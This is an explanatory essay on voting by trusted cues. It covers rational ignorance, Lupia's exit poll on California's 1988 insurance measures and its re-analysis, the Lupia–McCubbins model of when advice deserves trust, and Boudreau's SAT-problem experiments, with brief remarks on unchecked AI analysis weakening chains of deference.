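# Voting by Trusted Cues: Competent Decisions Without Comprehension, and What AI Changes

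## Choosing well without understanding the question

Voting by cues means deciding how to vote from someone else's stated position, such as that of a party, a trade union or a doctors' association, instead of studying the question on the ballot. It matters most in referendums and ballot measures, where citizens vote Yes or No on a law, which may concern insurance rates or the design of a pension fund. Critics see the practice as ignorance, while defenders see it as a division of labour, no more shameful than leaving the brakes to a mechanic. They disagree largely about what makes a vote good and how much a person who takes advice still has to know.

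Suppose a state asks its voters to decide on Measure 12, which would replace the flat price of household electricity with one that changes by the hour. The text is forty pages long, and Rosa, a renter who worries about her bills, reads none of it. She hears that the state's consumer association recommends a Yes, and she votes Yes. The recommendation is a *cue*, a signal about which option to choose that a voter uses in place of detailed knowledge. The association is the *cue-giver*, the person, group, panel or system whose position voters follow or react against. If Rosa had heard only that the power company wanted a Yes, she might have voted No, and the company would have been her cue-giver. An *information shortcut* is any easily obtained information that a voter uses instead of studying the question. Every cue is an information shortcut, but some shortcuts are not cues, such as Rosa's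 memory of last winter's electricity bill, which includes no recommendation.

### Why voters stay uninformed

Hardly anyone disputes that most voters know little. *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, by the legal scholar Ilya Somin, quotes the political scientist John Ferejohn on "the paucity of information most people possess about politics". *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, by the philosopher Christiano (2019), reports that between 30% and 60% of Americans have gotten basic political questions wrong in surveys over about sixty years.

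The standard explanation comes from the economist Anthony Downs. *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs, 1957) treats political information as something that takes resources, mostly time, to acquire. Gathering more makes sense only while the benefit outweighs the resources used. Voters benefit from working out which party would serve them best only if their single vote settles the election, which almost never happens. Downs therefore reached what he called a "startling conclusion": most citizens would be irrational to gather political information for the purpose of voting. He named this result *rational ignorance*.

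Suppose that 5 million people vote on Measure 12, and that forecasters can say only that the Yes share will be between 45% and 55%, with every result in that range equally likely. The range contains 500,000 possible vote counts, and Rosa's choice between Yes and No changes the result in only one of them, so her chance of deciding the outcome is 1 in 500,000. If the right outcome is worth $500 to her, voting the right way rather than the wrong way is worth a tenth of a cent. An evening's reading that raised her chance of picking the right side from 60% to 80% would be worth a fiftieth of a cent.

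The chance is even smaller in a national election. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimated it for the 2008 American presidential election, using the polls available a week beforehand. It multiplied the probability that a voter's state would be necessary for victory by the probability that the state would be tied if so. The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the presidency. The chance was highest in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, at about 1 in 10 million.

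These numbers settle the question less firmly than they seem to, because the total stakes of a public decision grow with the number of people it affects. The philosopher Toby Ord has proved a lower bound on the chance of a decisive vote, which Gelman discusses in *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024). In a single-level vote whose result is open, and where the forecast of vote shares has one peak, the chance cannot fall much below one divided by the number of voters. For an evenly balanced Measure 12, that means at least 1 in 5 million. If the right outcome is worth $500 to each of 10 million residents, then at the earlier odds of 1 in 500,000, a right vote is worth $10,000 to a voter who counts everybody's gain as her own, and the evening's reading is worth $2,000. Christiano makes the same point more generally, arguing that becoming informed can be rational for people who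 care enough about the common good. Downs's conclusion applies to voters who think mainly of their own return.

Christiano also objects that the theory mispredicts which voters are informed. If people were ignorant simply because ignorance is rational when one vote is so unlikely to matter, educated and affluent people should be at least as ignorant as everyone else, since they should be better at seeing the logic. In fact they know more. Christiano aims this objection at a "crude" version of the theory that later writers built, and Downs's own account at least partly answers it. Downs allowed that some people enjoy politics, expect a very close race, or want to sway other voters or lobby the government. He also described "free" information that people pick up in daily life, through small talk, the car radio or a newspaper at the barber's. A lawyer whose colleagues discuss tax over lunch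 learns without effort what a night cleaner would have to look up.

So rational ignorance is a tendency with exceptions, but it is still strong enough to make Rosa a fairly ordinary voter. Downs saw that voters who lack facts are open to persuasion, and that persuaders supply only the facts that help their side, so they can sway people without lying.

### Popkin's reply to the charge of incompetence

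Samuel Popkin, a political scientist with campaign experience, gave an influential answer to the charge that uninformed voters are not fit to decide. In *The Reasoning Voter* (Popkin, 1991), he accepted that most citizens do not know many basic facts about their government, but thought the usual preoccupation with this was a distraction. A civics exam that shows what voters don't know still misses what they do know, including whom to take cues from and how to assess a candidate.

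Popkin compared voters to investors, where other theorists had compared them to shoppers. A shopper who studies televisions gets a better television, but a voter who studies candidates gets "a better vote, not necessarily a better outcome", because the outcome depends on what everyone else does. If everyone else studies the candidates, a person who spends that time deciding where to invest their savings gets the better government as well as a better return. So people limit the effort they put into studying politics. They combine scraps of information from daily life, the news and past campaigns, and they test their opinions against those of people they trust and national figures whose judgement they have come to know. They use party labels as a default in place of facts they haven't gathered. Popkin called this *low-information rationality* and observed that most people know it as gut reasoning.

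Popkin argued that voters are right to notice some details that seem trivial. When a Rockefeller campaigning for office eats a knish, for example, he is communicating something about his relations with a minority. Voters can infer a lot from a little information because they fill in the rest from what they already believe about politicians and government.

They may not complete it accurately, and Popkin acknowledged that vivid information often outweighs duller but better evidence, that candidates can exploit loopholes in voters' reasoning, and that parts of his theory were conjecture. His case studies were three presidential primary campaigns, which he chose because primary voters can't use party labels to tell the candidates apart and know little about most of them. This makes primaries a hard test of whether voters respond to substance at all, but showing that voters choose as they would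 have with more knowledge requires a different kind of evidence.

### What counts as a good vote

Popkin's argument also leaves open what the reasoning should achieve. Under the *emulation standard*, a choice is competent if the voter would have made the same one with more information. A *correct vote* is one for the option that best fits the voter's own values and priorities, as researchers measure them. One can also set the voter's wishes aside and judge the choice against the *objectively best outcome*, the option that is best for the community however anyone votes. Some philosophers believe there is such an option, a "procedure-independent truth about the common good" in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

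Political scientists do not always distinguish emulation from the closely related idea of correct voting. *Voting Correctly* (Lau and Redlawsk 1997) proposed the correct vote as a more realistic demand on citizens than the interest and knowledge that classic democratic theory prescribes. It defined a correct vote as the one a person would have cast with full information, which is essentially emulation. *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections* (Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk 2008) describes two ways of measuring it. In laboratory experiments, people voted in a mock campaign, then received complete information about two of the candidates and said whether they would keep their choice. Ordinary surveys do not allow this, so researchers worked out which candidate best matched each voter, using the voter's preferences, the issues the voter thought important, and experts'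 judgments of where the candidates stood. In the experiments, the two measures agreed in just over 74% of cases, so about a quarter of the time a vote could count as correct by one measure and incorrect by the other.

Suppose a researcher asks Rosa what she cares about, and she gives low bills three times the weight of clean air. Experts expect Measure 12 to take $8 a month off a bill like hers and to make the air slightly dirtier. By her own weights, Yes is well ahead, so her Yes vote is a correct vote. But if she had a free week to read the forty pages, she would learn that the savings come from cheap power at night, and that the price will peak in the early evening, when her mother down the road has to run a dialysis machine. The researcher never asked about her mother. Knowing this, Rosa would have voted No, so her actual vote fails the emulation standard.

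Suppose that because of the evening price, enough households wait until bedtime to run their washing machines to prevent a deadly blackout in the state that nobody had foreseen. Then Yes was the best outcome, and Rosa helped bring it about with a vote she would have taken back if she had read the text. If the mother weren't in the story, Rosa's Yes would pass both tests of her own wishes, but it might still miss the best outcome, for instance if her $8 came from people poorer than she is.

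That last possibility shows the limit of what cues can do. An adviser who shares Rosa's interests can lead her to the choice she would have made herself, but nothing in the process ensures that this choice is good for anyone else. The usual defence of cues therefore rests on the emulation standard, which a study of California's 1988 insurance votes also tested. Some philosophers would accept a lower standard. *A minimal standard of democratic competence* (2025) counts voters as competent if they know how to vote for options that would not predictably end electoral democracy, and intend to vote that way. This may be a useful test when a would-be autocrat is on the ballot, but it can't separate better from worse votes on Measure 12, where either answer would meet the standard.

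### What the voter still has to understand

Rosa can meet the emulation standard without knowing how anyone prices electricity, but that doesn't mean she can meet it reliably while understanding nothing. She might understand any of three things: the analysis (the demand forecasts and the modelling of household bills), what the options would do to her and to others, and why the consumer association deserves her trust.

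A voter who follows a cue can skip the analysis entirely. Christiano rejects the view that people are justified in acting only if they themselves grasp the direct reasons for the action, a standard hardly anyone meets in modern life. People rely on the judgement of doctors, mechanics and friends, often knowing very little about the matter themselves, and get what they wanted. The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argued similarly in remarks that their university, UCSD (1998), published about their book *The Democratic Dilemma*. They pointed out that people take medicines without knowing all the conditions under which they do harm, and buy houses knowing next to nothing about the neighbours. On their account, a reasoned choice requires the ability to predict the consequences of one's actions, which is much less than full information.

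A voter still needs to know something about what the options would do. Rosa can leave it to the consumer association to work out whether she will save $8 or $3, but she has to know that Measure 12 is about the price of electricity to decide whether to listen to the association or to the hunters' federation. She also has to know what a Yes vote does, which can be hard to tell when a measure repeals a ban.

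Rosa needs a reason to trust the association, but it can be simple. Perhaps the association depends on fees from households like hers, has been right about earlier measures, and would lose members if it sold its recommendations. Downs described a similar constraint on parties, in which a party that suddenly abandons its ideology convinces voters that it is unreliable and loses votes. Without such a reason, Rosa may still choose correctly by luck, but she has no reason to expect the same result next time. She can also rely on someone else's judgment. Her brother, who follows energy politics, may vouch for the association, but then she needs a reason to trust him.

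Such reasons are harder to find in politics than at the garage, where a customer learns the next morning whether the car starts. Lau and colleagues point out that political decisions are further removed from everyday life and concern a more distant future, and that feedback on earlier choices is ambiguous at best. They therefore doubt that shortcuts that work well elsewhere will work as well in voting. Two years after the vote, Rosa may be unable to tell whether Measure 12 or a mild winter lowered her bill, so she may not know whether the association advised her well.

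Rosa trusts her brother, who trusts the association, which trusts its economist. The classic defenders of cues assumed that someone in such a *chain of deference* understands the question, in this case the economist who has worked through the forty pages. If the association instead gets its verdict from an AI system whose analysis nobody on its staff can check, there may be nobody in the chain who understands the question, though the endorsement on Rosa's leaflet looks the same. Can she or anyone else in the chain then have good grounds for trusting an analysis that none of them understands?

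## The 1988 California insurance votes

The best-known evidence that voters can use a cue instead of studying the issue comes from California's ballot of November 8, 1988, which had five rival car insurance measures. Premiums had risen 22% in 1986 alone, while consumer prices rose 3.1%, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Insurance Reform in California*, an account by the side that eventually won. After insurers blocked a reform bill in the legislature, consumer groups led by the activist Harvey Rosenfield put their own law on the ballot as Proposition 103. Insurers responded with competing measures, as did the trial lawyers who sue on behalf of accident victims. None of the five measures aligned with either major party, so voters couldn't rely on party labels.

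### Five measures and their backers

Proposition 103 would cut rates for car and other property insurance by at least 20% from their level a year earlier. According to its official summary, *Insurance Rates, Regulation, Commissioner* (1988), it would also base car premiums mainly on a person's driving record and require an elected commissioner to approve later rate changes. Ralph Nader, the country's most famous consumer advocate, signed the ballot argument for the measure alongside Rosenfield.

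The industry's main answer was Proposition 104, a "no-fault" plan in which a driver's own insurer pays for medical care and lost wages regardless of who caused the accident. Its official summary, *Automobile And Other Insurance* (1988), lists a 20% cut in some rates for two years, but also a clause cancelling Propositions 100, 101 and 103. Under California's constitution, if two conflicting measures both pass, the one with more votes prevails. So a driver who voted Yes on every measure that promised cheaper insurance could have helped defeat Proposition 103.

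Insurers also sponsored Proposition 106, which capped the share of an award that a lawyer could keep. *Attorney Fees Limit for Tort Claims* lists the caps as 25% of the first $50,000, 15% of the next $50,000 and 10% of the rest. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that lawyers often took between 33% and 40%. At those rates, the fee on a $1 million award would have fallen from at least $330,000 to $110,000. The trial lawyers' Proposition 100 offered discounts to good drivers and, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 100, Motor Vehicle Insurance Discounts Initiative (1988)*, barred the government from setting attorneys' fees in insurance cases.

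State assemblyman Richard Polanco and insurance executive Harry Miller proposed Proposition 101. It would have halved some rates until the end of 1992 and limited payments for pain and suffering to a quarter of the victim's economic losses. It had little support, even among insurers. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the lawyer who drafted the insurers' no-fault measure questioned whether Proposition 101 was constitutional.

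Consumer Watchdog puts the insurers' spending at over $60 million, the trial lawyers' at $16 million and the Proposition 103 campaign's at $2.9 million. The industry passed some of its money through organisations that looked like consumer groups, which made it harder for voters to tell who wanted what. The names on the ballot arguments were not much help either, because the word "consumer" could appear on both sides. In *Automobile Accident Claims and Insurance Rates* (1988), the official record for Proposition 101, Polanco appears as chair of "Consumers for Lower Auto Insurance Rates", while the argument against comes from Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*.

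About two weeks before the vote, the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll : Nader’s Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored* reported interviews with 1,376 likely voters. Roughly four in ten had not heard enough about Proposition 103 to form an impression of it, but 70% thought well of Nader, including 60% of Republicans. When asked whether they trusted lawyers or insurers more, voters most often answered "neither".

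| Proposition | Main backer | Yes in the October poll | Yes on election day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Trial lawyers | 36% | 40.9% |
| 101 | Polanco and Miller | 11% | 13.3% |
| 103 | Rosenfield and Nader | 50% | 51.1% |
| 104 | Insurance industry | 28% | 25.4% |
| 106 | Insurance industry | 37% | 46.7% |

Only Proposition 103 passed, by about 214,000 votes out of 9.5 million. The side with the least money won, but that result alone is weak evidence of how individual voters decided.

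### Lupia's exit poll

Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, tested this with a survey of people who had just voted on the five measures. Lupia applied the emulation standard, which the slides *Models from: The Democratic Dilemma* (2004) also use to define competence. Nobody can observe how the same person votes both with and without the information, so Lupia compared groups of voters who differed in what they knew.

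Four questions measured factual knowledge, each asking which of the five propositions would enact a particular policy. The policies were no-fault insurance, discounts for good drivers, limits on lawyers' fees, and a ban on redlining (treating customers worse because of where they live). To measure knowledge of the cue, the survey asked whether the insurance industry supported or opposed each proposition. The benchmark was the group that scored high on the factual questions and knew the industry's position. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the benchmark group's vote and that of every other group.

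| Group | 100 | 101 | 103 | 104 | 106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low knowledge, knew the industry's position | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| High knowledge, did not know it | 20.0 | 5.6 | 12.9 | 8.7 | 26.4 |
| Low knowledge, did not know it | 27.8 | 7.7 | 49.4 | 17.8 | 34.8 |

On Proposition 103, the Yes share among low-knowledge voters who had the cue was within a point of the benchmark group's, while the share among those without the cue was almost 50 points away. The gaps on Proposition 101 were small for every group, but nearly nine in ten Californians voted against that measure, so the groups had little room to differ.

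On Proposition 103, voters who knew the facts but not the industry's position (the middle row) came fairly close to the benchmark, so the facts and the cue could partly replace each other. The facts helped much less on Propositions 100 and 106. A likely reason is that a cap on lawyers' fees, as in Proposition 106, appeals to people who dislike lawyers until they learn that the companies those lawyers sue are behind it. Voters could know exactly what the measure capped without knowing who was behind it or why. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Insurance* argued that Proposition 106 would not lower insurance rates at all and that insurers had put it on the ballot to punish trial lawyers.

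Voters used the insurance industry's position as a cue to vote the other way. Those who knew its position were more likely to vote Yes on Propositions 100 and 103, which the industry opposed, and No on 106, which it had sponsored. The effect was not statistically clear on 101 and 104.

### The trouble with the knowledge scale

Lupia's gaps of almost zero are partly a product of the scoring. Each of the four questions had a box for each of the five propositions, and of these 20 boxes, 7 were right and 13 were wrong. A voter earned a point for each right box ticked and each wrong box left empty, and 10 points were enough for the high-knowledge group. But an empty box can mean "no" or "I have no idea". A voter who left all four questions blank would have scored 13 and counted as high-knowledge, while one who chose "don't know" each time would have scored 0.

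Guessing was a bigger problem than leaving whole questions blank, which real voters rarely did. Someone who ticked one proposition at random for each question would score 9 if all four ticks were wrong and at least 11 otherwise, which would put them in the high-knowledge group about 85% of the time. In simulations where the number of ticks also varied, about half of the guessers reached that group, compared with 71% of the actual voters. The benchmark for informed voting therefore probably included many lucky guessers, who would vote much like unlucky ones.

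A re-analysis of the original data for the article's 25th anniversary used a stricter scale that added a point for each correct tick, subtracted one for each wrong tick, and ignored empty boxes. With the threshold at 2 points, half of the voters qualified as highly knowledgeable, and a guesser had only a 5% chance of doing so. On this scale, low-knowledge voters who knew the industry's position were 8.4 points from the benchmark on Propositions 100 and 106, 6.4 points on 104, and a little over 3 points on 101 and 103. Those who didn't know it were still between 31 and 36 points away on 100, 103 and 106.

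The match is therefore no longer near-perfect, but on every proposition, low-knowledge voters with the cue were still closer to the benchmark than either group without it. This pattern holds less well if the threshold rises to 3 points. On Proposition 103, voters with the cue but few facts were then 10.5 points from the benchmark, compared with 7 points for voters with facts but no cue.

The questions tested only whether voters could match provisions to proposition numbers, and rescoring the answers cannot fix that. A voter could know which proposition banned redlining without knowing what the ban would do to her own premium. The "high-knowledge" voters had therefore shown far less than the full information that the emulation standard requires. It may not be very surprising that they voted like people who knew slightly less.

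### Similar votes and competent votes

Lupia did not randomly assign knowledge of where the insurers stood. Voters who knew may also have followed the news more closely, paid higher premiums, or already disliked insurers more, and any of these could have shaped their votes. Voting could also have influenced what people told pollsters about the insurers' position. Someone who had just voted against Proposition 106 might have assumed, when asked, that the insurers supported it.

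A match between groups can also hide many individual mistakes. Suppose 60 of every 100 fully informed voters would choose Yes, each for good reasons. If another 100 people with the same mix of interests picked at random, with a 60% chance of Yes, about 60 of them would also choose Yes, but about 48 of the 100 would have voted differently if they had been fully informed. Lupia's groups could match in this way because the comparison did not include what each voter wanted from insurance reform.

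Hostility to insurers could also explain the result. The Los Angeles Times' post-election commentary *Head-On Voter Collision Totals Special Interests* concluded that Californians "hate insurance companies even more than they despise attorneys". If so, low-knowledge and high-knowledge voters may have shared a grudge. This needn't count against them, since the insurer's gain on the price of a policy is largely the driver's loss, which makes insurers' preferences useful evidence of what would hurt drivers. But a grudge would lead voters to vote against their own interests where those coincide with the industry's. The same commentary called Proposition 103 "still bad policy" because it attacked high premiums without addressing the claims and legal fees behind them. By the emulation standard, that objection matters only if better-informed voters would have agreed with it.

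Lupia had been more guarded in an earlier dissertation, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991), which drew on a survey of insurance reform voters, a formal model and laboratory experiments. It concluded that voters could make the same choices they would have made with full information if they had enough credible people to take cues from. But without certain kinds of information, rational voters could pick the option that led to the outcome they liked least, which gave wealthy interests an opportunity to manipulate the result.

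### Proposition 7 and the missing preferences

Twenty years after the insurance votes, Burnett, Garrett and Mathew McCubbins, Lupia's co-author on *The Democratic Dilemma*, asked California voters what they wanted as well as what they knew. Their paper, *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, studied Proposition 7 of November 2008, which would have required utilities to get half of their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. Electricity companies were the main opponents, and the opposition campaign spent almost $30 million, compared with the supporters' $10 million.

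Student interviewers approached every other person leaving 13 polling places in San Diego, and 1,002 voters took part, about half of those asked. The interviewers first asked whether the voter favoured requiring much more renewable energy even if electricity rates went up. They then asked about two facts (the 50% target and the lack of any limit on bill increases), how the person had voted, and the utilities' position. A vote counted as consistent if someone who favoured the requirement voted Yes or someone who opposed it voted No.

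About 74% of voters were consistent, and knowing the facts or the cue made no detectable difference. As in 1988, voters who knew the cue behaved much like voters who knew the facts, but this time both groups also behaved like the third of voters who could answer none of the three questions. Lupia had assumed that better-informed voters are better at turning their preferences into votes, but Burnett and colleagues found no sign of this.

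However, a moderate effect had little chance of being detected, because only 2.4% of voters, two dozen people at most, answered all three knowledge questions correctly. Among supporters of renewable energy, the model estimated consistency at 36% for those who knew both facts but not the cue and 62% for those who also knew the cue, but these estimates were too uncertain to distinguish the two groups. Some voters may also have learned a fact, used it to decide, and forgotten it before the interview.

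The measure of consistency has its own weakness, since a person can want more renewable energy and still think Proposition 7 is a poor way to get it. Educated and politically knowledgeable voters leaned towards No. If they had spotted real flaws in the proposition, the survey would have counted some of its best-informed votes as mistakes.

Voters who favoured renewable energy were more likely to vote mistakenly than those who opposed it. Of those in favour, 35.7% voted against the proposition, while only 12.5% of opponents voted for it. This fits what the political scientists Shaun Bowler and Todd Donovan call the "defensive no", a habit of rejecting a measure that seems complicated or risky. In 1988, the Times' poll director had likewise suspected that many confused voters would vote No because it felt safest. But this habit can't explain Lupia's result on Proposition 106, where voters who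 didn't know the industry's position were more inclined to vote Yes than those who did.

Burnett and colleagues chose Proposition 7 because it was moderately well known. Two better-known measures shared the ballot: Proposition 4, on notifying the guardians of a minor who seeks an abortion, and Proposition 8, which defined marriage as between a man and a woman and drew well over $70 million in spending. Most people already have a view on abortion or marriage that they can apply almost directly to the ballot question, so a cue adds less than it does on a rule for power companies. Similarly, wider research on California ballot measures found that voters used shortcuts much less often than scholars commonly assume, and that most made reasoned choices regardless of how much they knew about the policy.

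Even on Proposition 8, campaigners thought a few words could matter. Attorney General Jerry Brown gave it a title saying that it "eliminates the right of same-sex couples to marry". Its supporters sued for wording closer to the measure's own text but lost because same-sex couples had already won that right in California.

The ballot is the only source of information that every voter sees, and Burnett and colleagues suggest adding a summary of about 250 words to it, similar to a nutrition label. This might help voters remember a cue when they need it. Their survey offers only weak support for the idea, since voters who could recall the utilities' position minutes after voting had been no more consistent than those who could not.

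## When advice is worth following

Some voters in the two California surveys knew where the companies stood, but neither survey could show why a voter should learn anything from a company's position. A company wants to win and can easily fake a recommendation. Lupia and McCubbins addressed this problem in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998) with a mathematical model of a voter who takes advice from someone who may be lying, and then tested the model on people.

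### A voter, a speaker and three beliefs

The voter in the model chooses between two options, x and y. For Rosa, x is a Yes on Measure 12 and y is a No. Before she chooses, a speaker tells her that x is "better" or "worse". The speaker also gains or loses by her choice, and nothing stops him from lying. Rosa is unsure about three things, and the model gives each of them a probability:

- b is the probability that x is better for her than y.
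- c is the probability that she and the speaker have *common interests*, meaning that they would prefer the same option if both knew the facts.
- k is the probability that the speaker knows which option is better for her.

Lupia and McCubbins then looked for equilibria, which are pairs of strategies that neither side could improve on, given what the other is doing. In some equilibria, which game theorists call babbling, the speaker's words carry no information and the voter ignores them. They proved that, apart from these, there is only one kind of equilibrium in which words keep their ordinary meaning. In it, an informed speaker tells the truth if he shares the voter's interests and lies if his interests conflict with hers. An uninformed speaker says whatever he thinks will get the result he prefers, and the voter believes what she hears.

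This second equilibrium requires that the speaker might be informed (k > 0) and is more likely to be a friend than an opponent (c > 1/2). Advice can guide Rosa only if she is more likely to hear "better" when x is better than when it is worse. An uninformed speaker's advice doesn't depend on the truth, so it adds equally to both probabilities. An informed friend says "better" when x is better, and an informed opponent says it when x is worse. Since the speaker is a friend with probability c and an opponent with probability 1 − c, Rosa's chance of hearing "better" is k(2c − 1) higher when x is better. This difference is positive only if both conditions hold.

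Even when both conditions hold, Rosa may not follow the advice. She may already be almost certain about Measure 12, or a mistaken Yes may harm her far more than a mistaken No. The model's full conditions compare the reliability of the advice with both her starting odds and her stakes.

If c is below one half, Rosa does best to ignore the speaker's advice when he loses nothing by recommending either vote and both sides know this. If she does the opposite of what he recommends, a speaker who expects this will swap his words. A power company that wants a No from Rosa, and knows she always votes against its advice, will tell her to vote Yes.

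The probability c also varies by question. Rosa and the power company may want opposite outcomes in a vote on prices but the same outcome in a vote on preventing blackouts. She can therefore trust a speaker on one measure and distrust him on another without being inconsistent.

### How often the advice is right

A simplified case, offered here as an illustration, turns these beliefs into a single number. Suppose Rosa has no leaning either way, so b is one half, and a wrong Yes would hurt her exactly as much as a wrong No. An informed friend always gives her the right answer, an informed opponent always gives her the wrong one, and an uninformed speaker is right half the time. The probability r that the cue is right is then

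r = kc + (1 − k)/2 = 1/2 + k(c − 1/2).

For the consumer association, Rosa might put k at 0.9 and c at 0.8. Its recommendation would then be right 77% of the time. A neighbour who shares her interests to the same degree but seldom follows energy policy might have a k of 0.4, which lowers r to 0.62. For a group that the power company secretly funds, k might be 0.9 and c only 0.3. Its advice would be right 32% of the time, so Rosa would do better to toss a coin. More knowledge makes an adviser more useful only if the adviser is likely to share her interests. The company's group would do her less harm if it knew less, since with a k of 0.4 its advice would be right 42% of the time.

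The same arithmetic shows when advice should change a voter's mind. Suppose Rosa starts out 70% confident that Yes is better, and uninformed speakers still guess at random. If the association recommends No, her confidence in Yes should fall to 41%, so she should switch. The same recommendation from the neighbour should lower it only to 59%, so she should stay with Yes. In this simple case, she should switch only if r is higher than her starting confidence.

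Rosa decides by what she believes about c and k, but the quality of her decision depends on their true values. If she mistakes the company's group for an independent consumer body, she expects to be right 77% of the time but is right only 32% of the time. Lupia and McCubbins call this deception and reserve "enlightenment" for persuasion by a speaker who knows the truth and tells it. If she instead wrongly suspects the association of working for the industry, she ignores it and is right 50% of the time, no better than a coin flip. A speaker can therefore persuade a voter who merely believes the speaker is informed and friendly, but a voter without much other information needs that belief to be correct to decide well.

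k may be lower than it looks if the speaker relies on an AI analysis that nobody has checked. The calculation also assumes that the endorsement is genuine.

### What can stand in for personal trust

Few voters know lobbyists or campaign spokespeople well enough to judge their motives. Lupia and McCubbins therefore extended the model with three outside forces that can make a speaker believable regardless of character: verification, penalties for lying, and costly effort.

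In their model, verification replaces the speaker's message with the true one, with probability v, before the voter hears it. In the simplified case, this raises the reliability of the cue from r to v + (1 − v)r. If v is one half, the reliability of the company's group rises from 32% to 66%, even if the group lies as often as before. Journalists and rival campaigns provide a less complete safeguard, because their corrections usually come after the lie and reach only some of the people who heard it.

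The prospect of a check can also change what speakers choose to say. The economist Rasmusen modelled a politician who can investigate a lobbyist's information before deciding. The lobbyist has reason to be truthful because a false statement may be wasted effort, but the politician would rather not have to investigate. Making checks easier need not solve the problem. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a persuader who, as verification gets easier, eventually turns from persuasion to falsification, such as fabricated engagement or padded counts, and then to repression if verification becomes easy enough.

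A penalty for lying works if it is larger than what the speaker could gain from the lie. Rosa then doesn't need to know whether the speaker is on her side, only that lying would leave the speaker worse off. The consumer association faces this kind of penalty because it risks losing members. A fine of $100,000 would deter a small charity but would hardly matter to a company with $50 million at stake.

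Costly effort means that the speaker has to pay to say anything. His willingness to pay shows that the outcome matters to him, so voters can learn something even from a known opponent. Suppose the power company spends $30 million on advertisements against Measure 12. Rosa can disregard every claim in them and still infer that the company expects to lose a great deal if the measure passes. If she also believes that customers would save most of what the company lost, she has a reason to vote Yes.

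The company can't easily defeat this inference by saying the opposite of what it wants, as it could when talk was free. A $30 million campaign for a Yes would fool Rosa, but it would also persuade many viewers who take advertisements at face value, so the company would be helping to pass a measure it opposes. This helps explain how Californians in 1988 could use the insurance industry's position as a reason to vote the other way. It also explains why a company might prefer to campaign under another name. The inference is weaker when what hurts the opponent doesn't benefit the voter. If the company opposes Measure 12 only because new billing software is expensive, Rosa can learn little about her own bill from its spending.

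### Coin tosses and prisons

Lupia and McCubbins first tested the model in a laboratory, with one person as voter and another as adviser. The adviser said "heads" or "tails", then the voter predicted the result of a coin toss and earned $1 if correct. In some trials the adviser earned money when the voter was right, and in others when the voter was wrong. Hidden die rolls could decide both the adviser's interests and whether the adviser knew how the coin had landed, so the experimenters could vary what the voter had reason to believe. In some trials they added a penalty for lying, a chance of verification or a charge for speaking.

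A coin toss fits the model closely, since b is one half and every prediction is clearly right or wrong. The experimenters could therefore measure separately whether a voter followed the advice and whether she chose as she would have if she had known the answer, which an exit poll does not distinguish. They compared trials in which the model predicted both outcomes, neither, or only that the voter would follow the advice. In the last case, the voter has good reason to trust an adviser who then misleads her. Lupia and McCubbins concluded that people can choose competently without detailed knowledge. But the voters had no prior convictions about the coin toss for the advice to overcome.

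In their survey experiment, interviewers asked 1,464 people a real political question, whether spending money to build more prisons was a good or a bad idea. A randomly chosen fifth heard only the question. The others first heard that a talk show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed the spending, which made four more groups of about 290 people each. The interviewers also asked how much the host knew about the effects of building more prisons, and how often the respondent agreed with him on political issues.

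These last two questions stand in for k and c. If the model is right, a host's position should sway people who think he is knowledgeable and usually agree with him, and it should matter less to everyone else. Lupia and McCubbins also compared these perceptions with ideology, since conservatives might follow Limbaugh simply because he is conservative too. They concluded that perceived knowledge and trust were more fundamental influences, and that shared ideology persuades people because it suggests the speaker agrees with them and is knowledgeable.

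The evidence for that ranking is weaker than the evidence that the hosts mattered at all. The researchers randomised which host people heard about and what position he took, but not what people thought of him. Someone who had just sided with Limbaugh on prisons might have rated him as more knowledgeable to justify that answer. General agreement on politics is also only a rough measure of common interests on prisons. Because the prison question has no agreed right answer, the survey could measure whether a host persuaded people but not whether the persuasion helped them.

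### Boudreau's mathematics problems

Boudreau (2007), in *When Do Simple Cues Make Citizens Smart?*, looked for a task with a right answer that people could partly work out for themselves. The 369 participants, all students at a large public university, answered math problems from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each problem had two possible answers and a 60-second limit. Students earned 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and neither earned nor lost money for a blank. Like voters, the students brought some knowledge of their own and varied widely in skill, which Boudreau could measure using their SAT scores.

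A control group worked alone. In the other groups, one randomly chosen student acted as the endorser. The endorser saw the correct answer but could tick either option, and the experimenter read the choice aloud. In one condition, the endorser earned 50 cents for every student who answered correctly, so the endorser and the other students had common interests. In the other conditions, the endorser earned 50 cents for every student who answered wrongly, but faced either a penalty for lying or a chance that the experimenter would replace a false statement with the true answer and charge the endorser $2.

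The table shows average earnings per problem in cents. The lower-scoring students had SAT math scores between 450 and 620, and the top-scoring students had 740 or more.

| Condition | All students | Lower-scoring | Top-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| No endorser | 13 | 7 | 25 |
| Common interests | 42 | 36 | 42 |
| $15 penalty | 39 | 36 | 43 |
| Certain check | 39 | 43 | 42 |
| $5 penalty | 10 | 6 | 19 |
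| $1 penalty | 17 | 13 | 23 |
| 90% chance of a check | 25 | 25 | 27 |
| 70% chance of a check | 16 | 18 | 15 |
| 50% chance of a check | 23 | 26 | 25 |
| 30% chance of a check | 8 | 2 | 15 |

When the endorser clearly had no reason to lie, students earned an average of 42 cents, roughly triple the control group's 13 cents. A student who answered every problem would have to get 92% of them right to average 42 cents, and 63% to average 13 cents. On their own, the top scorers earned more than three times as much as the lower scorers, but with a trustworthy endorser there was no statistically clear difference between them.

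The $15 penalty removed the temptation to lie because it was larger than what the endorser could usually gain by lying. There were usually 11 students answering, so a lie that turned all of them from right to wrong would improve the endorser's result by $11, from a loss of $5.50 to a gain of $5.50. Penalties of $5 and $1 were too small to offset that. Under these weaker safeguards, the top scorers never did significantly better than those who worked alone, but the lower scorers, who had less to lose by listening to a doubtful source, improved in four of the six conditions.

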